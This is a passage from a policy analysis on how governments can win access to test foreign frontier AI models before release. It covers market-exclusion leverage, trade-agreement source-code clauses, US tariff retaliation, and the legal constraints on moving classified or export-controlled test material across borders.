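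The board then tested the agreement by conducting inspections and investigations in Hong Kong from September to November, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB'S Vacating 2021 Determination Under HFCAA Lowers the Risk of Delisting* (2022). On 15 December the board announced that it had secured complete access for the first time, which reset the three-year clock. Later that month, Congress shortened the period to two years. The first inspection reports, published in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits inspectors reviewed, which indicates that the access was real.

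PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) credits the Act with giving the board its leverage and describes access to American capital markets as "a privilege and not a right". The board had an obvious reason to praise the law, but DLA Piper gives the same explanation. The timing also strongly supports it, because China agreed within two years of the Act after refusing for more than ten, though its slowing economy may have made foreign capital more valuable.

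Several things made the threat effective. The Act required the SEC to ban trading once the deadline passed, so p was close to 1 unless Congress changed the law. American investors could buy plenty of other shares, so a ban would have hurt them much less than the Chinese companies, which could not easily replace their New York listings. And the PCAOB was asking to do what it already did in dozens of other countries.

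The threat also put pressure on Beijing, which was causing the problem. Alibaba's auditor could not open the company's files without Beijing's permission, however much Alibaba wanted to stay in New York. Beijing gave permission because it did not want its biggest companies to lose American investors. In the model's terms, the United States got the home government to lower H.

A country without a dominant market could not easily win cooperation this way. To get the American government to stop delaying British tests, Britain would have to threaten something that government valued, and a ban on one Anthropic product would probably not be enough. Britain would also be asking for much more than audit papers, whose theft could embarrass a company. A stolen frontier model without safeguards could help someone attack a power grid.

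Three years' notice is also far too long to get access to a particular AI model, since the developer will have replaced it by then. A state could, however, use a long deadline to win a standing right to test each new model.

Even the United States did not keep every Chinese company on its exchanges. Two weeks before the August agreement, Sinopec and four other large state-owned Chinese companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have made it easier for Beijing to agree, because it removed some of the most sensitive companies from the American market. A developer could similarly sell most of its models in a country but withhold the one it least wants the government to test.

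### ChatGPT in Italy and DeepSeek in South Korea

Regulators have twice interrupted a popular chatbot and then negotiated with its developer, both times over personal data.

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, the Italian data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI, which had no office in the EU at the time, switched ChatGPT off in Italy the next day. On 11 April the Garante published a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of the month. ChatGPT came back on 28 April.

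In those four weeks the Garante obtained a fuller privacy notice, a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and an age-confirmation step for Italian users. It continued its investigation after the service returned. It did not request or receive access to test the model.

The bargaining model fits this case well. The Garante had already carried out its threat. ChatGPT was four months old, so few Italian organisations depended on it, and the changes OpenAI had to make were cheap. OpenAI also had more than Italy at stake, because data protection authorities across the EU apply the same law and were considering how to respond to ChatGPT. By contrast, when the Garante blocked DeepSeek in 2025, the companies behind it denied that they operated in Italy.

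DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission found problems with how the chatbot handled personal data, including the transfer of information to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reports that the commission recommended a temporary suspension and DeepSeek accepted. The app disappeared from South Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February 2025. A commission official said he knew of no other country where DeepSeek had suspended its service voluntarily.

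The suspension applied only to new downloads. The Edge Malaysia's *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says* (2025) reports that people could still use the website, and that DeepSeek had acknowledged neglecting some of the country's data protection rules. In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without their consent, and had stopped that month. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the prompts already sent. DeepSeek also published a privacy policy in Korean and let users opt out of having their conversations used for training. The app returned to the stores on 28 April.

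So the commission got an account of where the data had gone, and one transfer was stopped. The ten-week halt to new downloads gave officials much more to bargain with than South Korea's AI act would have, since the act's maximum fine is about $20,000.

Neither regulator asked for anything as demanding as a test of an unreleased model, and neither developer's home government is known to have objected, so C was small and H was probably close to zero. Both cases are good evidence that closing a market can get a foreign developer to answer questions and make modest changes, but much weaker evidence that it would get the developer to hand over a model with its safeguards off.

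### Launching late, or not at all

A developer can also respond to a demanding regulator by staying out of its market. This is still uncommon. By the Centre for the Governance of AI's count, nearly nine in ten model releases reached the EU on time.

Some companies have released AI products in the EU months later than elsewhere. Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to the public in the United States and Britain in July 2023, but not in the EU until May 2024. OpenAI released its video generator, Sora, in most of the world in December 2024, and in the EU and Britain about eleven weeks later. The EU's AI Act alone cannot explain the Sora delay, because Britain does not have that law.

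The companies' explanations may not be reliable. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* observed in 2023 that technology firms were withholding services from Europeans and blaming new EU laws. A company that wants a law repealed has a reason to blame it, even if the real cause is a shortage of computing power or an unfinished translation. Still, Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* expects the Act to delay or prevent some European launches, partly because meeting some of its requirements means changing the model itself.

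Google's Bard shows how a regulator can benefit from a delay. Google made the chatbot available in 180 countries in May 2023, but not in the EU. In June the Irish Data Protection Commission said Google planned to launch Bard in the EU within days but had not yet given the regulator a detailed briefing or an assessment of the privacy risks. Google postponed the launch to 13 July. By then it had given users more information and more control over their data, and had promised the commission a report after three months.

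The commission never had to threaten a permanent ban, and a testing state might not have to either. In the model, a 5 percent chance of losing a year's profit is an expected loss of $20 million. A two-month delay that was certain to happen would put about $67 million at risk, which is more than the $55 million that cooperation costs when the home government objects. The true loss would be smaller, because many customers would use the previous model and switch later. But ministers would probably find a short delay much easier to impose than a ban, and the developer would know that.

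Delaying release in one country does not ensure that the test happens before release elsewhere, though. While that country's officials waited for access, people everywhere else could use the model, including people who wanted to attack that country. A developer that thought the market was small might also decide that it was quickest to release there last every time.

### Whether EU rules travel with the model

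A small state would need less leverage of its own if the safeguards required in a large market spread worldwide. Researchers call this the Brussels effect. It can happen because other legislatures copy EU law or because companies find it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought the second route particularly likely among large American technology companies whose systems the AI Act would classify as high-risk.

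Legislatures have copied the Act less than its drafters hoped. The think tank CEPA mentions two AI laws in Peru that follow the EU's approach, but it found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. The law firm Slaughter and May also sees similarities between the Act and South Korea's law.

The dispute about companies is more important for frontier models. Schwab and colleagues report that Joel Christoph, a researcher at Harvard, argued in April 2026 that firms can split AI compliance by market. The EU's data protection law made companies rebuild the way they stored and processed data, which left them no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the thorough risk assessment only for Europe. Most of the expense is in building the model, so keeping two sets of documents adds little cost. Christoph makes an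 exception for frontier models, because EU rules may eventually require changes to the model itself.

Schwab and colleagues also report that M. V. Iradukunda had argued the opposite in 2025. On this view, developers that sign the EU's code of practice would follow it everywhere, because its safety measures already apply to the model and customising a model for each market would cost too much.

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content, and two companies have responded differently. Anthropic announced that it would add a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, to text from future Claude models worldwide because it did not "yet have a durable way to scope it by region" (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). In October OpenAI said it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in the EU, and let API customers choose whether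 to have the watermark (reported in Southern, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, 2026).

So Anthropic spread the rule, while the other company largely contained it. Anthropic's "yet" suggests that it might also contain the rule once it knows how. But a watermark is a poor test of Iradukunda's argument because a company can add one without retraining the model, by changing how the software chooses between likely words.

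Filters are also easy to vary, and Anthropic used different ones for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to vary, because a second version of the model would need its own training and its own computers. Slaughter and May say that running different models for different regions often takes a prohibitive amount of computing power. Iradukunda is therefore probably right about changes to the weights, and Christoph is probably right about documents and filters.

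Testers' access would not spread to other countries in either case. If Anthropic let the AI Office examine Fable 5.1, the Canadian institute would gain no right to do the same. Canadians would benefit if the EU's tests led Anthropic to retrain the model, but their government might never learn what the tests had found. In an earlier article, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) proposed a standard summary of each evaluation so that a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could judge it without repeating the work. Other governments could then learn the results, provided the AI Office or the developer was willing to share them.

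### Leicht's case that the leverage is fading

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht doubts that even the EU can keep using its market this way. He argues that laws that use a consumer market to influence foreign companies work best the first time. Mid-level officials negotiate the details while few politicians are paying attention, and by the time opposition forms, companies have already built their compliance departments. He thinks this may explain the success of the EU's data protection law. Each later attempt meets resistance sooner, and both AI and foreign regulation of American companies are now political issues in Washington. If a rule becomes too annoying, the developer can ask the US administration for help.

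In the model's terms, Leicht is saying that H has risen and p has fallen, and there is some evidence for both. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* cites a Reuters report that the Commission proposed postponing some of its AI rules in November 2025 after pressure from large technology companies. It also quotes Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, who in April 2026 blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act for "90 percent of issues" in US-EU cooperation.

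The Centre for European Reform was more optimistic in 2023. It argued that the EU was still the world's largest importer of digital services and that no other global standard had replaced the EU's rules. It said that if the EU's influence faded, overconfident lawmakers would be to blame. American politics has changed a good deal since then, but the size of the European market remains a reason for companies to comply.

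The watermarks are also evidence against Leicht's stronger claims. According to Slaughter and May, the rule was extremely controversial among programmers, and Anthropic's announcement made many people angry. Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI moved to comply within about two months of the rule taking effect. However, complying placed little burden on the companies, and Leicht's argument is about rules that become burdensome. A demand for access to an unreleased model might well be burdensome.

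Leicht does allow that many countries acting together could have some influence. In *The Awareness Gap*, he mentions regulation across large parts of the world as one way for countries that AI has left behind to slow its progress. Acting together would also strengthen a threat made to secure testing. If ten states like the one in the model jointly threatened exclusion, with the same 5 percent chance of carrying it out, the developer would have $4 billion at stake. Its expected loss would be $200 million, far more than the $55 million cost of cooperating.

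But each of the ten states would be tempted to let the other nine block the model while its own companies kept using it. The developer could offer early access or a new data centre to the first government to drop out. A threat on that scale would also be more likely to make the developer's home government intervene, and its tariffs could cost the ten states more than the tests were worth to them.

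## Trade agreements and retaliation that limit such demands

A government that wants to make testing a condition of sale may have already agreed not to in a trade agreement. Many recent agreements contain a source-code clause, in which each government agrees not to demand the source code of the other country's software before allowing it to be sold. According to *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins et al., 2024), negotiators introduced the clause because some governments were acquiring foreign technology by making companies disclose it in order to do business. But the clause can also obstruct a government that only wants to inspect an AI model for dangers. The United States may also impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules it considers unfair, even if they have signed no such clause.

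### Three versions of the clause

The USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, protects algorithms as well as source code, as Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* shows. The CPTPP links Britain with Japan, Canada, Australia and other Pacific countries. Its source code clause, reproduced in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, is older and covers only mass-market software. Britain and Japan also have a separate agreement, which gives regulators more freedom.

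| Clause | What it protects | What regulators may still require |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code and any algorithm expressed in it | Access for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" |
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, but not software used for critical infrastructure; no mention of algorithms | Changes to the code to comply with the law, but not access to it |
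| UK-Japan, Article 8.73 | Source code and any algorithm expressed in it | Access for the same purposes as in the USMCA, without the word "specific", including for bodies that certify products; also access to enforce a remedy |

All three clauses apply only when a government requires access as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. They do not restrict voluntary testing, so AISI can examine any source code a company chooses to show it. Digital trade chapters usually exclude government procurement, according to Jones and colleagues. A ministry buying software can therefore ask for more access than a regulator can demand from every seller.

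A developer normally cannot enforce the clause on its own. Its home government would have to bring the dispute, and no government seems to have taken such a dispute to a ruling under the USMCA's digital trade chapter. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), kept by the trade-compliance association ICPA, had found no completed panel report by October. Lawyers are therefore arguing mostly from the agreement's text.

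### Who has promised this to the United States

The USMCA limits the demands Canada and Mexico can make of American developers. Japan made a similar promise in a separate agreement with the United States. The CPTPP clause protects Cohere, which is Canadian, but not OpenAI, because the United States left the CPTPP's predecessor in 2017.

Britain has source-code clauses with the EU, Australia, Singapore, Ukraine, Japan and the other CPTPP members, but neither Britain nor the EU has one with the United States. An American developer therefore cannot invoke such a clause if Britain or the EU, which have the best-known testing bodies outside America, demands its code. China belongs to neither the USMCA nor the CPTPP, so those agreements do not protect Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Z.ai.

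Ownership of a model, as well as its developer's location, affects whether a trade promise covers it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Australia's promise to Britain does not cover Gemini if DeepMind's American parent owns the model.

Source-code clauses have still influenced European law on American models. Jones and colleagues report that the EU narrowed its plans for the AI Act to keep them consistent with clauses it had signed with other countries.

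### Queries, training code and weights

A government that demands API access for testing is probably safe under all three clauses, because testers who only query a model never see its code. Jones and colleagues are less sure, pointing out that an API includes code written for outsiders to interact with and that a panel could reasonably treat an API as source code. They recommend that future agreements exclude APIs explicitly. That would be a sensible precaution, but using a program is not normally the same as getting access to its source code, even when the developer removes the safeguards.

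Training code is source code by any definition, so a demand to inspect it is much riskier. Canada could demand it from an American developer for a specific investigation, but not as a routine condition of sale. The CPTPP has no exception that allows access, though its clause might not cover a model that a developer offers only to selected partners, since that is hardly mass-market software.

The USMCA forbids demanding a program's source code as a condition of selling "that software" or a product containing it. This wording gives a testing state such as Canada one argument for demanding a developer's training code. The developer sells the trained model but keeps the training program in-house, so Canada could say that they are different pieces of software and that the clause protects only the one on sale. A panel might well reject this reading, because it would leave some of the developer's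 most valuable code unprotected.

Lawyers disagree most about whether the clause covers model weights. Jones and colleagues explain how it could. The agreements do not define source code, and computer scientists have not settled on a definition. People often count machine-learning models as "code" because a computer can execute them. On this reading, the clause might even cover training data.

The better reading is probably that the USMCA's source code clause does not cover model weights. Training produces the weights as a set of numbers, and programmers do not write them as they write source code. The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps", and those steps are in the program that runs the model, which uses the weights in its calculations. Even if the weights count as part of the algorithm, the clause protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and developers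 normally store weights in separate files.

CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, proposed adding an AI annex to the USMCA. The three governments would agree to "refrain from mandating disclosure of AI model weights" as a condition of marketing an AI application. The request is some evidence that the existing clause does not plainly cover weights, although lobbyists sometimes ask for a rule just to remove doubt.

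Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky oppose the annex. In a July letter published by the Office of Rep. Schakowsky (2026), they too described it as an expansion of the existing rules, and they asked the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, to remove the source-code clause. As of October, ICPA had found no government proposal on weights.

CCIA's wording would also leave a gap, because it mentions disclosure but not access. If Canadian testers examined the weights on the developer's servers without copying them, Canada could argue that the developer had disclosed nothing.

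### A duty to submit every model

Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a fellow at the Law Commission of Canada, argues in Policy Options (2026) that the USMCA's exception covers specific proceedings but not routine oversight. The article compares this to stopping Canada's health ministry from inspecting how companies make drugs. The campaign group Public Citizen (2025) says a regulator may struggle to justify an investigation until it has seen the code, and so may get access only after someone has been harmed.

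Both have a point, but the exception is wider than they suggest. It covers an "inspection" or "examination" as well as an investigation, and regulators commonly inspect businesses that aren't suspected of wrongdoing. Canada could pass a law requiring its regulator to open a separate examination of each new model, naming the model and the risk it is looking for. The United States would reply that examining every model makes access to the code a condition of sale, which the clause forbids. A power to examine a model for a stated reason would be easier to defend than an automatic requirement to submit every model.

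The UK-Japan text suits a standing duty better, because it omits the word "specific" and allows for certification. But its exception, like the USMCA's, covers only certain kinds of public body. AISI has no regulatory powers, so it might not count as a "regulatory body". The separate regulator that the Commons committee proposed for Britain would solve this problem.

These limits matter only if the duty covers source code, or weights on the broader reading. A law requiring developers to let officials query every new model with its safeguards off would probably not need the exception. Appleton, a trade lawyer, recommends something close to this for Canada in *The Code Canada Has Not Written*. He wants compulsory evaluation of high-risk AI through confidential inspection and tests of what a system does, with a security justification for each measure.

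A security justification could help a government defend a testing requirement under some trade agreements. The general exceptions in most agreements cover matters such as public order and the protection of life and health, and Jones and colleagues cite experts who would reserve them for exceptional, high-risk cases. The World Trade Organization's services agreement also has a security exception, but it mainly covers military supplies, nuclear materials and measures taken during a war or another international emergency, so it does not fit routine peacetime testing well. The USMCA and the CPTPP have broader security exceptions, which allow a government to take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests.

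Canada could therefore defend a demand for the weights of a model that is good at hacking, even if a panel decided that weights were source code. The United States would find it awkward to object, because it has long argued that each government may judge its own security needs. The defence would be much less convincing for a law about misleading advertising or unfair hiring.

### Tariffs without a treaty

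The US government can also retaliate against countries that have not broken any agreement. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign practices and respond with tariffs.

On 21 February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum about foreign taxes, fines and regulations that affect American companies. In it he promised tariffs or other measures against burdens that were discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer significant funds or intellectual property to a foreign government or that government's favoured companies. He also told the Trade Representative to consider reopening investigations into digital services taxes in six countries, including Britain and France.

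The US government could easily describe an order to deliver model weights as a transfer of intellectual property to a foreign government. Testing on the developer's servers does not transfer the model, so the US would have to object that the testing is discriminatory or disproportionate.

The threats broadened in August 2025, when Trump warned countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory that he would impose extra tariffs and restrict exports of American technology and chips. Chip restrictions would directly hurt a testing institute, which needs chips to run the models it downloads. In December the Trade Representative's office named Mistral AI among the European companies that could face restrictions if the EU did not change how it treated American firms.

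The pressure continued in February 2026, when Greer said that new Section 301 investigations would cover discrimination against American technology companies (Appleton, 2026, *The Rules Washington Is Writing*). In March, the annual US report on foreign trade barriers listed Canada's plan for a government cloud under Canadian control, along with its laws on streaming and online news. It also criticised Japanese subsidies for AI chips as a disadvantage to American cloud companies.

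None of the measures that Appleton takes from that report requires AI models to be tested. He believes that testing is open to challenge too. Canada's June 2026 AI strategy promised that its AI safety institute would evaluate models, which he thinks conflicts with the USMCA's rules on data and intellectual property. That seems overstated for voluntary evaluations, since they don't make access to a model a condition of sale. A compulsory scheme would be a more likely target.

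Policy Options considers CCIA's requests a good guide to what American negotiators will ask for next. It notes that the March report criticised Canada's cloud plans in much the same terms as CCIA had five months earlier. The proposed ban on demanding model weights could likewise become an American negotiating position, though a single example is weak evidence.

Some governments have already accepted limits on their digital policies in return for better trade treatment. According to CCIA, the EU agreed in August 2025 not to introduce network usage fees, which online services would have paid to internet providers for carrying their traffic. Appleton counts nine "reciprocal trade" agreements with the United States that prohibit digital services taxes. The agreements also require the other country to adopt restrictions equivalent to those the United States imposes on third countries. If the United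 States restricted exports of a frontier model to a third country, a signatory might have to restrict them too, which could stop its testers from sharing the model with colleagues there.

### What Canada got for repealing its digital tax

Canada's digital services tax fell mainly on large American technology companies. On 29 June 2025, the day before collection was due to begin, the government announced that it would repeal the tax as part of wider trade talks with the United States. The repeal became law in March 2026. ICPA points out that American pressure led to the repeal without any panel ruling on whether the tax broke the USMCA.

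Canada did not get a lasting settlement in return. DLA Piper's *US declines to extend the USMCA* (2026) reports that on 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the USMCA, which remains in force until July 2036 but now faces annual reviews. Trade talks broke down in August. In September Canada imposed surtaxes of up to 50 percent on some American goods, and the United States banned imports of certain Canadian alcohol, dairy and vehicle products. Prime Minister Mark Carney still told Parliament that he would not bring the tax back.

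A tax costs companies much more than a few weeks of testing, so the US government might not fight as hard over a testing law. But this kind of retaliation hurts the testing state's exporters, and the bargaining model in the previous section included only the developer's potential losses. Canada's car makers and dairy farmers would have good reason to object to bearing losses for the sake of access to an AI model.

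### Do such rules single out American companies?

American officials and companies object that a rule can look neutral and still fall almost entirely on American firms. CCIA's proposed annex would therefore have governments avoid "arbitrary numerical thresholds of user base or compute power" that disadvantage particular suppliers. For example, a Canadian law covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would apply to the leading American developers but, by outside estimates, not to Canada's own Cohere.

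The USMCA gives this objection some legal force. Article 19.4 forbids a government from treating another party's digital products less favourably than "other like digital products". Two Democratic members of Congress argue that this wording is so broad that it effectively prohibits laws on dominant technology companies, because those companies are concentrated in a few countries (Office of Rep. Jayapal, *Jayapal, Goodlander Urge USTR to Revise USMCA Provisions*, 2025). They want the rule changed partly because it could obstruct American laws as well.

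A testing state can answer that its law applies to every company whose model crosses the threshold, including Chinese companies, and would apply to Cohere if Cohere built one. It can also argue that a model able to break into a power company's network is not "like" one that cannot. This defence is stronger if the threshold is based on what a model can do rather than on computing power, which is easier to check but only a rough guide to danger.

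Britain and the EU have no equivalent of Article 19.4 with the United States, but the WTO's services agreement generally requires them to treat services from all member countries equally well. Britain would therefore take a legal risk if it tested American models but exempted equally capable Chinese ones to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

The US government would also have trouble calling the tests themselves unfair, because CAISI runs similar tests on American models. It could more plausibly object to a foreign government making the tests compulsory, since CAISI's agreements let companies withdraw.

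## Moving sensitive test data across borders

Testing a foreign developer's model sends sensitive material across a border, even when the developer agrees to the test and its government allows it. The questions may draw on secret intelligence about weapons, and the answers may contain working instructions for making one. Most of the laws on such material were written before chatbots existed, and several countries' laws can apply to the same conversation.

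### What travels, and in which direction

| Material | Usual direction | Who a leak would hurt | Main law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about weapons or cyberattack | Tester to developer | The public, and the tester, whose questions lose their value | Official secrecy, nuclear and arms rules, export rules |
| Transcripts of answers | Developer to tester | The public and the developer | Export rules, nuclear rules, confidentiality agreements |
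| Newly found software flaws | Either way, then to the software's maker | Everybody who uses the software | Export rules, China's reporting rules |
| Details of safeguards | Developer to tester | The developer, and anyone the safeguards protect | Trade-secret law, confidentiality agreements |
| Personal data | Either way | The people it describes | Data-protection law |
| Results | Tester to developer, ministers and allies | The developer, and the public if they show which safeguards fail | Confidentiality agreements, official secrecy |

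A model's answers can be more dangerous than the test questions. In the anthrax test that The Star described, the chatbot listed materials and equipment and gave step-by-step instructions. Anyone who stole the transcript would have had those instructions without needing to get past any safeguards.

Testers have reason to hide even harmless questions from a model's developer, because the questions may end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and others, who found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Developers can promise not to keep the questions, but testers have to trust them to keep that promise.

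### Classified and nuclear information

Britain marks its sensitive information as official, secret or top secret. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, an official or contractor can go to prison for making a damaging disclosure about subjects such as defence. Information generally keeps its marking when it is reused, so a one-line test question that a biologist writes from a secret report may be secret too. If so, the biologist could not send it to a commercial server whose staff have no clearance.

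Governments exchange classified material under security agreements, such as the 1961 agreement between Britain and the United States. The receiving government usually promises to protect the material as well as the sender would and not to pass it to a third country without consent. If a secret report contained American intelligence, Britain's AI Security Institute would need American permission before showing the report, or a test question based on it, to another ally.

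American classification mostly covers information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so a recipe for a biological weapon does not become classified just because a company's model wrote it. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts all data on their design and manufacture, whoever produced it, unless the government has declassified it. If the Act is read that way, a model could produce a restricted document from public sources, and the developer could break the law by sending it to London.

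No court has fully settled how far the act binds private people. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. Few developers would want to reopen that question for the sake of a safety test. Britain has a 1958 agreement with the United States for exchanging nuclear-weapons information, which gives AISI an official channel for such a test that most other testing institutes lack.

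### Export rules on questions and answers

A model's answers may need an export licence even if the model itself does not. The US State Department's arms regulations cover technical data on listed weapons, including some biological agents adapted for war. The Commerce Department's rules also cover more ordinary biology, such as technology for producing certain pathogens, and can require a licence even for exports to an ally. British export law has similar controls on what a tester sends abroad from London.

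These export controls generally do not cover information that is already public. That helps testers a good deal, since models learn largely from published text. But a good biology test checks whether the model can supply practical details that textbooks leave out, or combine scattered facts into a method that works. It is unclear whether such a combination still counts as public information. Because the developer exports the answers, it would face the penalty for wrongly treating them as public.

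Under both sets of American rules, sending unclassified technical data is not an export if the data stays encrypted from sender to recipient, the encryption meets certain technical standards, and the data is not stored in certain countries. AISI could use this exemption to move a transcript between its offices. The exemption is less useful for running the test, because a computer has to decrypt a question before a model can answer it.

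### Company secrets and personal data

Confidentiality agreements usually govern what testers may do with the details of a developer's safeguards. Trade-secret law also applies, and under the US Economic Espionage Act, stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. A tester who keeps to the agreement is not stealing, but one who forwards a description of a filter to another ministry may risk prosecution. In Britain, members of the public can also request documents from AISI, but the Freedom of Information Act exempts material received in confidence, which should partly reassure the developer.

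Hurel and colleagues would also have the contract require testers to destroy the developer's data after testing and to report any dangerous ability to the developer within a fixed number of hours. These terms are sensible for the private evaluators that the framework covers, but a government might have trouble complying with either, because it has its own record-keeping duties and may not be free to tell a foreign company what it has found.

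Personal data is usually the easiest category to handle, because testers can invent the people in their questions. It is harder to avoid when the developer shares real users' conversations to show how its filters work. British data-protection law allows transfers abroad if the data will be adequately protected there. Since October 2023 this has included transfers to American companies that join a certification scheme, and other companies can use standard contracts. AISI could also try to rely on the law's national security exemption. EU law has similar transfer rules.

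### Data held in China

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, one of the law's two limits on foreign testing, requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement body. According to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021), this applies to multinational companies with operations in China. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) lists the ordinary company fine as 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and the managers responsible can be fined as well.

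Article 31 of China's Data Security Law provides for controls on sending "important data" abroad, whoever receives it, so it could affect even a research institute with no enforcement powers. Regional and industry authorities list what counts as important, and a Chinese developer might have to check whether its test records are listed before sharing them with AISI.

China issued new countermeasure rules in April 2026. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) describes 20 articles aimed at foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's interests. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* advises companies to consider the rules when they transfer data across borders. A foreign order for a Chinese model's test data might provoke a response under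 these rules, though a request probably would not.

Stricter rules apply to software flaws. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products, or in products they use, to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The ministry shares the reports with other bodies, and some reach an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (Schneier, 2021) notes that people in China may not give details of a flaw to anyone overseas except the product's maker.

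If AISI tested a Chinese developer's online service and the model found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, the developer might have to report the flaw before anyone had fixed it. AISI might also be unable to get the details from a Chinese partner. AISI could avoid both problems by downloading the weights and running the test in Britain. Western export controls on hacking tools, by contrast, generally exempt ordinary flaw reporting.

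### Fifty questions about anthrax

A biologist at AISI might write 50 questions from a secret report on a hostile state's anthrax programme, then want to put them to a model on a server in Virginia and share the results with Japan's AI Safety Institute.

The questions cannot go to an ordinary commercial server. AISI could ask for a test in a secure American facility, with staff cleared to see British secrets, but the US government would then be involved and would probably learn the questions. Rewriting the questions from published papers would be simpler, but someone with the authority to do so would still have to confirm that the new versions revealed nothing secret. A question about one unusual way of drying spores could reveal what British intelligence knew, even if all the information in it came from a journal.

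Once the questions are unclassified, AISI still has to check whether sending them needs a British export licence. The nuclear rules do not apply. The American developer has to check whether the answers contain controlled technology before it returns them to London. The arms rules could also apply if the answers concern spores prepared for use as a weapon. No personal data is involved.

Sharing the full transcripts with Japan would raise these questions again. Britain has had an agreement with Japan on protecting classified information since 2013, but it would not remove the need for American consent if the original report contained American intelligence. Passing on controlled answers might also require the US government's permission, and the developer's contract might forbid it. AISI could probably tell Japan that the model gave "substantial help with producing anthrax" with only the developer's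 consent. But Japan's experts could not then check whether the answers were correct, or whether AISI had chosen the right threshold for "substantial" help.

In practice AISI would do best to rewrite the questions without the secret knowledge, keep the transcripts in London and send Japan a summary. This is lawful and fairly safe, but the original questions were valuable because of that knowledge.

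### Bringing the tester to the model

Testing on the developer's premises works well for documents. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read certain material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. If the material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could summarise it for them. The documents don't have to leave the building, but what a foreign tester learns from them can still count as an export.

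Testing on the developer's computer works less well for secret questions, because the tester has to enter them there. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log and review testers' sessions to prevent theft of the model, but those logs would contain the questions. The framework rates seven kinds of access against a list of security risks, and it rates access to test data and results among the least risky overall. However, it rates the risk of accidentally exposing them as high, and a government with secret questions would care most about that risk.

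In May 2024 the British government announced that AISI would open an office in San Francisco that summer. Staff there can meet developers' engineers and visit their premises without flying from London. AISI can also hire Americans, who are allowed to see controlled technology that their British colleagues are not. But a file sent between the two offices still crosses a border, and American authorities may be able to obtain documents kept in San Francisco with a warrant. A treaty protects consular archives, which may shield the office's documents if it is legally part of a consulate, but not if it is only a rented workplace.

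A third possibility is an isolated computing environment, a set of machines cut off from the internet with strict controls on what anyone can copy out. Depending on where the machines are, either the developer has to send its weights to Britain or the British government has to send its test questions to the United States. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information, invites responses from firms that build cross-domain solutions, which control what passes between networks at different levels of security. These could let a summary out of a secret network while keeping the questions in, but the call does not show that Britain has a facility ready for foreign models.

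### Hiding the model and the questions from each other

A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, offers a way around that choice. It encrypts whatever it holds in memory, so even the owner of the data centre should be unable to read it. The chip's maker builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. The tester and the developer each compare this fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on. If the two match, the tester uploads the questions and the developer uploads the model. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the intended recipients, and shuts down.

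AISI and Anthropic tried this in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's secret questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the material, run the test and return the result. The pilot suggested that agreeing on a test would take much longer than running it, but it put no real secrets at risk.

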